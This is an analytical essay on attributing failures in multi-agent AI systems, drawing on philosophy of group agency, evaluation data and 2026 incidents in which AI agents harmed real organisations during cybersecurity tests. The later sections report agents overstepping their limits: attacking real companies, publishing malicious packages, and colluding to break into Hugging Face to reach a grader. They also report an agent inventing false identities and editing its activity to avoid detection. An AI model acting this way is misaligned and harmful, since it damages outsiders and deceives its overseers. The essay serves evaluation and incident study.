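Jenkin finds this too harsh. Someone who glances at the pencil may automatically believe for a moment that it is bent, which hardly seems irrational. Austerity also ignores differences of degree. For example, imagine two employees who get excellent reviews. One believes the work is going well but can't stop feeling inadequate, while the other feels confident but keeps believing they are about to be fired. Jenkin considers the second employee's belief more irrational than the first employee's feeling, because emotions are less responsive to reasons than beliefs are.

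Her own view, *Architectural Sensitivity*, keeps the requirement but makes a failure less irrational the stronger the barrier that caused it.

| Case | Barrier | How irrational |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's street and railroad | Weak: it disappears once he thinks of both together | Highly |
| Feeling inadequate despite good reviews | Moderate: reassurance and therapy can help over time | Moderately |
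| The amateur who overlooks castling | Strong at any one moment, moderate over years of practice | Moderately |
| The bent pencil | Strong | Very slightly |
| A perfectly closed-off system, if there is one | Complete | Not at all |

She calls the relation inversely proportional, but she presumably means only that irrationality falls as the barrier gets stronger, since under strict inverse proportion irrationality would never reach zero.

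In reply to the objection that the strength of the barrier is just a stand-in for how much control a person has, Jenkin points out that the two can vary separately. People can control what they see by closing their eyes, although vision is strongly encapsulated. Stereotypes can influence ordinary reasoning despite a person's efforts to stop them, even though there is no barrier in that case. She also rejects the objection that the employee who feels inadequate merely possesses the reason to a lesser degree, because this employee can use it perfectly well elsewhere, for example when listing achievements on a CV.

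The argument rests on judgements about cases, and Jenkin accepts that those judgements could be mistaken. A reader who regards the anxious employee as unlucky rather than irrational has less reason to give up Lenience. But the Lewis case is still difficult for Lenience, and the pencil case for Austerity, so some intermediate view looks right for people.

### From minds to AI systems

Jenkin writes only about human minds, so applying her view to AI systems is an extension. It is attractive because her measures of a barrier correspond to things an evaluator can check, such as which information gets through, how quickly, how often, and with how much effort. If the desk model knew it could have opened the reservation with one call, the barrier was weak and its failure to look was serious. If it had no way to see the reservation or question the lookup model, it was not irrational to rely on the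 report.

But Jenkin starts with a single person whose mind has several parts. It is uncertain whether two models are parts of one agent, and a theory about the parts of an agent can't settle that. She also limits her claims to individual beliefs and doesn't say when a whole agent is irrational.

The barriers also differ in how they can change. She argues that people are to blame partly because they can often weaken a barrier through attention, practice or therapy. A model with fixed weights can't do this from one run to the next unless the harness stores something for it, but a developer might remove the barrier in minutes by changing a setting. When the barrier caused the failure, the system's design seems more at fault than the model's reasoning.

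### Three consistent models and an inconsistent majority

Voting can make a group inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose three models check whether the rules forbid a cancellation. The rules forbid it if the ticket is basic economy (*P*) and the customer has no insurance (*Q*).

| Model | *P* | *Q* | *P* and *Q*: forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
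| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model applies the rule correctly to its own reading of the facts. But a majority of the models conclude that the ticket is basic economy, a majority that the customer has no insurance, and a majority that the cancellation is not forbidden. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who study group decisions, call this the discursive dilemma.

If the mother has a basic economy ticket and no insurance, model B misread her insurance and model C misread her fare. Both are perception failures, and no model reasoned badly. Yet the system accepts two premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, which would be a clear reasoning failure in a single agent.

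List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent judgements, treat all members equally, and settle each proposition by the same rule using only the members' judgements on that proposition, while always producing a complete and consistent result. A designer therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions, and a common choice is to vote only on the facts and derive the conclusion from them. In this example, that would mean refusing the cancellation, although two of the three models answered that the rules allow it.

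The choice of procedure affects how well the system responds to reasons. Suppose each model gets each fact right 80% of the time, independently, and never misapplies the rule. If one model is right with probability *x*, a majority of three is right with probability

*m*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³

One model identifies a forbidden case with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so a majority vote on the conclusion is correct in such a case with probability *m*(0.64) ≈ 0.70. A majority vote on each fact is correct with probability *m*(0.8) ≈ 0.90, so both facts are right with probability about 0.80. The same calculation applies to a basic economy customer who does have insurance and may therefore cancel.

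| | One model | Vote on the conclusion | Vote on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an uninsured customer | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| Refuses an insured customer | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| Responsiveness | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

By this measure, the group responds to the lack of insurance better than any of its members does, and how much better depends on how it counts votes. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a score for the whole system applies to the models inside it, or that the models' scores apply to the system.

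### What makes one point of view

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it is organised to form consistent judgements and goals and to act on them. Such a group's judgement on a particular question can differ from the majority opinion of its members.

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), the philosopher Carol Rovane argues that a commitment to making beliefs and aims fit together unites them in a single rational point of view. This commitment involves resolving contradictions, ranking aims and working out what everything jointly implies. The beliefs and aims don't have to belong to one body or one stream of consciousness. On this account, several people who pursue a project that requires such unity can form one agent, and a single human being can contain more than one agent. An agent committed to unity can still be inconsistent, and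 others can then criticise it for this.

Her account concerns persons, so applying it to software is another extension. The lookup model and the desk model would be better candidates for sharing a single point of view if the system compared their claims with the reservation, sent contradictions back to them, and changed its decision as a result. It is debatable whether a fixed script for doing this amounts to a commitment, but an evaluator can at least show the system one of its contradictions and see whether anything changes.

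Heng tested something close to this with models that matched terms across several catalogues. A chain of matches can end up treating two different entries in the same catalogue as identical, even when each match looks reasonable. A single model given all the candidate matches left no such conflicts in 40 tasks. Separate calls to the same model, each given only one pair of catalogues, left conflicts in 9 of the 40. Checking individual pairs caught none of these conflicts, but checking the whole network removed them in all nine tasks.

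But the repair was crude. Every call involved in a conflict dropped its own match, which made the system consistent without identifying which matches were wrong. The system deleted 47 matches to resolve nine conflicts, and its overall accuracy score fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.774.

Sometimes the agents in a conversation shouldn't form a single point of view. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private information and act for different principals (the people or organisations they represent). An airline's agent and a customer's agent may each have a legitimate reason not to tell the other everything, so it would make little sense to call the two of them an irrational group.

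### One model counted in several ways

The same difficulty arises within one model if an evaluator samples it several times. Suppose a model judges the mother's case like A, B or C above, each a third of the time. Every individual answer is consistent, but a majority vote over the samples may not be. With three samples, the majority accepts *P* and *Q* but rejects "*P* and *Q*" 22% of the time. This rises to 37% with five samples, 74% with 15 and over 99% with 101, because the vote shares get closer to the model's underlying proportions, which are two thirds for *P*, two thirds for *Q* and one third for "*P* and *Q*".

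The model reads records unreliably but reasons consistently from each reading. The contradiction arises in the voting procedure, so it would be misleading to conclude that the model holds a contradictory belief.

Giving one model several roles doesn't create new information either. Heng showed gpt-6-sol a log of 60 events in which three teams changed a shared setting, reversed the changes and applied them again, and asked it to name the current version. In half of the tests, Heng hid the last event. That event could be any of three operations, each leaving a different version in place, so a guess would be right a third of the time.

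| Condition | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, medium reasoning effort | 40 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| One answer, high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Planner and verifier roles | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| One added sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The poor results with the event hidden were expected, because the log was identical in all three cases and no method could reliably beat a guess. The model made no mistakes once it had the fact. Without it, the model's stated confidence dropped from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, so it apparently recognised that it lacked something.

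A companion study that Heng cites found that models behaved differently in the same situation. When the event was hidden, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version from just before it in 76 of 80 tasks, as if the event had changed nothing. That assumption was unsupported, but the task required an answer, and any answer would have been unsupported.

A team can fail even when it has the relevant information. In a task from TeamBench, a team of models shared a budget of 20 commands. Heng found that ordinary teams exceeded the budget in all five runs. Teams that could see the running total still exceeded it in four of five, although they used a median of 29 commands instead of 70. When the harness refused any command after the twentieth, no team exceeded the budget.

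Heng concludes that a limit shared by several agents needs an owner that enforces it, and says that no single command in such a run is a mistake. The second claim is plausible when the agents can't see the team's total. It is harder to accept when an agent can see that the team has used up its 20 commands and issues another anyway. That agent seems to have a reason to stop and to ignore it, which makes this a reasoning failure of one agent as well as a weakness in the design.

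### What labels for team failures can show

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used scheme for labelling failures in multi-agent systems. Expert annotators derived its 14 failure modes by closely reading 150 run records, and their agreement was high (κ = 0.88). A language model then helped label more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

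| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
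| Checking the result | Stopping too early; little or no checking; incorrect checking |

The categories show where in a system a problem arises but not which agent had the reasons. "Withholding information" describes what the sender did, but the same event is an access failure for the agent that needed the information. "Ignoring another agent's input" describes the receiver, which had the information and didn't use it. "Acting against one's own reasoning" is listed under misalignment between agents, although an agent can do it alone.

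Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists repeating steps (15.7%) and acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) as the most common failure modes, but *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages differ between versions of the MAST paper. The rates also depend on the system. In the investigation agents studied in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), withheld information accounted for 0.8% and incorrect checking for 9.1%. Incorrect checking showed the largest gap between failed and successful runs, for example 66% against 14% with Gemini-3-Flash. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because approving a wrong result is one way for a run to fail.

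Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, labelled 3,211 failed debates in which several models answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. They labelled 1,390 as containing a failure of reasoning or task understanding, and 14 as containing misread output from a tool or other source of evidence. Taken at face value, these counts would mean that the models reasoned badly about a hundred times as often as they misread that evidence.

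The two counts can't be compared directly, because the 1,390 covers the whole family of reasoning labels and the 14 is a single label. The reasoning family includes 351 debates in which models misunderstood the question, which is closer to a perception failure, and 764 with unsupported assumptions or guesses, some of which may have come from a lack of evidence. The family that contains the 14 misreadings covers 1,430 debates with problems in using tools or evidence, slightly more than the reasoning family. In 715 of them, the models didn't find the right evidence or connected it to the wrong part of the question, and in 300 they ignored a result or didn't share it.

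The number 14 is also uncertain. People checked the automatic labels on a random sample of 200 debates, which would contain about one of these cases on average, so good overall agreement gives almost no evidence of whether the labelling missed other misreadings. Pitre and colleagues note that their debates included few tasks that depend heavily on tools, so the models had less tool output to misread than many agents do.

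They found reasoning errors in 35% of failed debates and 35% of successful ones. Failures to recover from an error were much more common in failed debates (94% against 37%), so they conclude that recovery matters more than the initial mistake. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a debate that lasts several rounds and ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. The model that labelled the failed debates also knew that they had failed, whereas a model that didn't know the outcome labelled the successful ones.

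An experiment in the same study is more informative than the labels. Pitre and colleagues compared teams with and without retrieved evidence on the same two sets of questions, which require combining several facts. The evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three to seven models made no significant difference. About half of the failures without evidence therefore seem to come from a lack of access to evidence, even if a person reading those debates would have seen bad guesses and hasty agreement.

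Lack of access to the right answer doesn't explain every failure in these debates. In 13.5% of the debates, one or more models in the minority started with the right answer and the group ended with a wrong one. This happened more often with seven models (17.7%) than with three (11.4%). The models could read one another's answers and explanations, so the others could usually see the correct answer, though they may have had no good reason to trust it.

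According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't remove all of these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. The results on voting and shared budgets support this, though a more careful model would probably also help the team that kept issuing commands after its budget ran out.

### Changes that nobody in the conversation sees

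Sometimes the deciding fact is in neither agent's context because the world changed after someone looked. Heng created such cases in the telecom part of τ²-bench by making three kinds of hidden change:

- *Outdated read*: account data changes after the agent has read it and before the agent acts on it.
- *Changed permission*: an action that the rules allowed becomes forbidden during the conversation.
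- *Silent reversal*: the system undoes a change that the agent has already made.

There were 12 altered tasks, and Heng ran gpt-6-sol on them in three harnesses. One had no extra checks, and another compared each change with the current policy conditions before carrying it out. The third also recorded what the agent had read, blocked an action if that information had changed since, and sent the agent a notice if something undid a completed change. On seven tasks, ordinary policy checks were enough to prevent the violation. The other five needed the full harness:

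| Hidden change | Result | No checks | Policy checks | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated read (2 tasks) | Violations | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| | Average τ²-bench score | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Silent reversal (3 tasks) | Violations | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| | Average τ²-bench score | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The silent reversals are clear access failures, because the agent had made the right change and had no sign that anything had undone it. When the harness sent a single notice, the agent made the change again in all 15 runs.

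The outdated reads are harder to classify. The agent had read the figure several turns earlier and could have checked it again, but didn't. Relying on the earlier reading was reasonable if such figures rarely change during a conversation, but would have been bad reasoning if the instructions had warned that they might. In the harness with policy checks, the τ²-bench grader failed to detect the problem at all, giving full marks to runs in which the agent acted on an outdated figure every time.

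These tests show what happens when hidden changes occur, but not how often such changes occur in practice. Heng designed both the changes and the harness that catches them, and tested only one model in this experiment. The agent does not always fail to check, since it looked again without help in two of the other tasks.

### Reporting such failures

An evaluator can handle these ambiguities by stating which level of the system each claim is about, as in the three diagnoses of the two-model desk. The evaluator then no longer attributes the failure to a single agent, which datasets such as Who&When require, but each claim becomes testable. Replaying the desk model with the true record shows whether it can apply the rule, and replaying the lookup model shows how often it invents a shared fare.

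The purpose of the evaluation should decide which level matters. Otherwise, a developer could pick the most flattering one. An airline choosing a desk model for a new system needs to know how that model handles accurate reports. If the airline is buying the finished system instead, it cares about forbidden cancellations, whichever model causes them.

Treating the whole system as a group agent can be useful for that buyer because it lets the evaluator measure how the system responds to a missing insurance policy, as in the voting example. But the description fits only if the system can detect and resolve its own contradictions. Otherwise, calling it an agent adds little to saying that it cancels tickets it shouldn't. The label can also obscure where the fault is, since "the system reasoned badly" could describe three models that reason well but misread their inputs.

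An evaluator could also report only which repair works, without discussing reasons. This suits the silent reversals, where one notice fixed every run and adding it doesn't require a theory of group agency. For the two-model desk, though, either correcting the lookup model's report or showing the desk model the record would prevent the cancellation, so a successful repair doesn't reveal which model made the mistake. Knowing which repair works also doesn't help much in predicting new cases. An airline that lets the desk model see the record still doesn't know whether the lookup model will make the same kind of inference when it reports on refunds or upgrades.

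The best default seems to be naming the level and reporting the repairs that the evaluator tried. Claims about a group agent make sense for systems that have been shown to reconcile their parts. For the airline desk, the evaluator might report that the lookup model inferred a fare that the record didn't support, that the desk model applied the rule correctly to what it received, and that showing the desk model the record prevented the cancellation in 18 of 20 replays.

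## Harmful actions taken on false information

The cause of a failure matters more when an agent has harmed someone outside the test. Suppose an airline tells its agent that it is practising on a copy of the reservation database and asks it to cancel every booking, but the database is live. If the agent sees no sign that the database is live, it has acted reasonably on false information. If passengers start complaining and the agent doesn't connect the complaints with its cancellations, it has overlooked evidence. If it concludes that the passengers are real and keeps cancelling, the false information no longer explains its behaviour.

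Evaluators had to make this kind of diagnosis several times in 2026. Agents took harmful actions against real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests by Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### Three questions

An evaluator can ask three questions in order:

1. What did the evaluators tell the agent?
2. What did the agent observe that contradicted this, and what did it make of it?
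3. What does the agent do when someone tells it the truth?

The evaluators' statements show which false belief might excuse the action. A false belief excuses an action only if the action would have been acceptable had the belief been true. For example, cancelling bookings in a practice copy of a database harms nobody, so an agent that cancelled real bookings has a good excuse if it had good reason to believe the database was a practice copy.

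To find out what the agent observed, the evaluator needs a log of everything that reached it. The agent's written reasoning shows what it noted, but not always why it acted. The evaluator can replay the run with the false statement corrected to see what the agent does.

| Contrary evidence in the original run | When told the truth | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | It stops | Access failure: it acted reasonably on false information |
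| Present, but the agent never mentions it | It stops | It misread the evidence or failed to draw the conclusion |
| Present, and the agent explains it away | It stops | Reasoning failure about the facts |
| Present, and the agent accepts that the target is real | It stops only when told that it has no permission | Unsupported assumption about what it may do |
| Any of these | It goes on | The false information was not needed for the harm |

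If nobody knows what the agent could see, the diagnosis is open.

### The misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which this happened. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden data, called the flag.

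Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. All the models therefore started with the same false information from a source they had reason to trust. Designers of such exercises also make their targets realistic, so a target's realism was only weak evidence that it was real.

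The models responded differently to stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026 and partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that certified its connections. It never re-examined this conclusion. When automated scanners began installing the package, it mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise.

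An internal research model also treated the systems it reached as simulated for most of its run. Later it noticed that one of them had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an operational failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, a longer assessment by Anthropic (2026) called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also conceded in that assessment that its July report had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

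### What the replays added

When Anthropic replayed the runs with edited evidence, stronger signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had several times seen signs that it was on the real internet and noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. The false statement therefore explains much less of its behaviour than the July report suggested.

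Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so telling it this would have tested nothing. Its unsupported belief was that it had permission, which it inferred from the shared name and from being able to reach the company. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. To test what an agent does when told the truth, an evaluator has to correct the belief that the action depended on, which may not concern the fact that the setup misstated.

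The internal model had looked best in July, when Anthropic cautiously suggested that newer models might respond more appropriately. But it continued the attack in most replays, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. If it never realised in those replays that the target was real, it weighed the evidence poorly. If it did realise and continued anyway, the fault is more serious, and the original run was misleading about how it behaves when it knows a target is real.

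Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5's interpretation of the evidence was biased. It showed each tool output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely to take the outputs as signs of a real system. This is good evidence of bias if the copies had also been told there was no internet access. If they hadn't, some of the difference is reasonable, because a model that has been told this should need more evidence to conclude otherwise.

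Asking Mythos 5 directly was less useful. It gave inconsistent answers about whether its actions might have done harm, and more readily admitted that they might have when told that no outside observer would see the answer. Analysis of its internal activations gave only weak evidence that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed.

### Misjudging the risk and ignoring it

Biased reasoning and recklessness are different errors. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *B* the value of finishing the exercise, and *H* the harm of attacking a real organisation. On a simple view, going ahead is defensible only if the expected harm is smaller than the benefit:

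*pH* < *B*, or *p* < *B*/*H*

Let *p* be the probability that the target is a real company. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as leaving an exercise unfinished, the agent should stop once *p* passes 1%. An agent reasons badly about the facts if its estimate of *p* is lower than the evidence supports. It is reckless if it goes ahead even though its own estimate is above the limit. An agent that is 90% sure it is in a simulation may be right about the odds, but going ahead would still be reckless because a 10% chance that the company is real is above the limit.

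Modest evidence is enough to reach such a limit. Suppose that, after being told there is no internet access, the agent reasonably puts the chance of a real target at 1 in 1,000. An observation ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation raises this to about 1%. A second such observation, independent of the first, raises it to 9%, and a third to 50%. The original statement can therefore become a poor excuse within a few steps, even if it was a good one at the start of the run.

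Mythos 5 seems to have made both errors. It reasoned badly about *p* when it dismissed the date and the certificates. It also observed that the next step would work whether or not *p* was true and then took that step, which left *p* out of the decision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

By contrast, nothing in the instructions to OpenAI's agents suggested that their attack was allowed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack, which took place in July and targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each target and said that any other approach would fail.

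About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Dividing responsibility among them is a separate problem, but many agents left clear evidence of what they knew. They often wrote that the attack was out of scope, and METR saw no case in which an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

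The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the exercises, but they wrongly believed that the grader would read their run records and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the warning that other approaches would fail was false. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in learning about the grader or gaining access to it.

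If someone had told the agents the truth about the grader, many of them would probably have submitted their flags without attacking Hugging Face. That would show that the false belief gave them a motive, but it would not excuse the attack, because breaking into another company would have been just as forbidden if the grader had worked as they believed.

Defects in the test had a similar role. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. An impossible task explains why an agent fails, and perhaps why it searches widely, but the agent can still report that it found no solution instead of cheating.

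At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials. These agents could therefore recognize reasons for restraint, though METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

Requests from other agents make it harder to determine what the agents had been told. METR notes that the agents receiving these requests may have taken them as instructions, and one researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases. Some may have treated the group as having more authority than it had. That would be a mistake about permission, as with Opus 4.7, but it would be harder to excuse in agents that had already written that the user had not authorised the attack.

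METR couldn't run replays on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted investigations of this kind to examine whether an agent would do worse things under different circumstances. The agreed terms of this investigation didn't cover that question. The finding about scope also comes from automated searches of only 10 to 30 run records, so it doesn't establish what every agent understood.

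### AISI's runs with internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code.

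| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |

The difference is suggestive, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the public internet or forbid them to deceive people. Leaving out a rule is different from giving false information. The missing rule against deception is a weak excuse for inventing false identities, since few people would need to be told not to do that.

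In several runs, the prompt wrongly marked the intended way into the target as out of scope, so the exercise seemed to have no permitted solution. But AISI reports that agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. This comparison is uncontrolled, but it roughly shows how agents act when told the truth, and it suggests that the faulty prompt was not the whole cause.

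The agents' understanding of their targets is much less clear. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The agent had found the software project by searching for names from the exercise, and apparently believed, wrongly, that the project was connected to it. When someone publicly warned that the agent's code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This shows that it was trying to avoid detection, but an agent that took the other person for a character in the exercise might have done the same.

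The newsletter LobsterBlog quotes an agent as reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". Even if the quotation is accurate, it matters whether the agent wrote this before or after it started deceiving people. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, so the diagnosis is still open. Replaying the run from just before the agent created its first false identity, with a plain statement added that the project and its maintainers are real, would help settle it.

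Mythos 5 took harmful actions in a test at Anthropic, which had told it that it was offline, and in one at AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. This is some evidence that the model can behave this way without being given false information about internet access. The two tests differed in many other ways, though, and the model took no such actions in 34 of its 43 runs at AISI.

### Faulty setups and bad intentions

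A fault in the test does not excuse the model's actions. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and this is very likely true. But the harm required both an open connection and a model that kept going. Closing the connection protects outsiders but does not change how the model weighs evidence. The same model could make the same mistake in ordinary work, where no one has promised to isolate it.

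Evaluators can come to accept this excuse when they read a run from the agent's point of view. In its July report, Anthropic largely accepted what the models had written about being in a simulation. An automated monitor that Anthropic later tested on the Mythos 5 run missed the incident because it too accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. METR found that the AI models it used for analysis often adopted the perspective of the agents they were reading about. Evaluators are less exposed to this influence if they first read only the log of observations and estimate from it how likely the target was to be real.

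The opposite mistake is to treat a harmful action as proof that the model wanted to do harm. An agent that breaks into a real company because it believes the company is simulated has not chosen to hurt anyone. Even a reckless agent may be indifferent to the harm rather than seeking it. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done, and some tried to stop the task. Mythos 5 also stopped when it had unambiguous proof that the target was real, which would be odd if it had wanted to damage real systems.

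These findings come from the developer's own investigation, and Anthropic has agreed to an independent one by METR. They don't apply to AISI's runs, where the same model tried to hide what it had done. Still, deceiving people to complete an assigned task is different from wanting to harm them, and a developer would have to correct the two differently.

### Harmless only when the target seems real

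If replays show that a model attacks whenever it believes the target is simulated and always stops when it believes the target is real, that might seem to clear the model completely. In a sealed exercise, attacking is the assigned task, and a model that refused would be useless for measuring what attackers could do.

This is still an important finding about the model, because it means the model's good behaviour depends on its beliefs being right. If it attacks 80% of the systems it believes are simulated, and mistakes a quarter of real systems for simulated ones, it will attack 20% of the real systems it meets in such tasks. Anyone who can persuade it that it is in a test can also remove its restraint. The model may even convince itself that it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, if that belief lets it continue with the task.

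This tendency is hard to measure safely. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their results show that they would break the limits of an exercise, but not how often they would attack a target they believed was real.

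An evaluator could learn more by varying the evidence in steps, from a bare statement that the system is sealed to unambiguous proof that it isn't. At each step, the evaluator would record how often the model goes ahead and the model's stated probability that the target is real. A test that includes only the two extremes could give the same score to a model that stops at the first serious doubt and one that stops only when it is certain the target is real.
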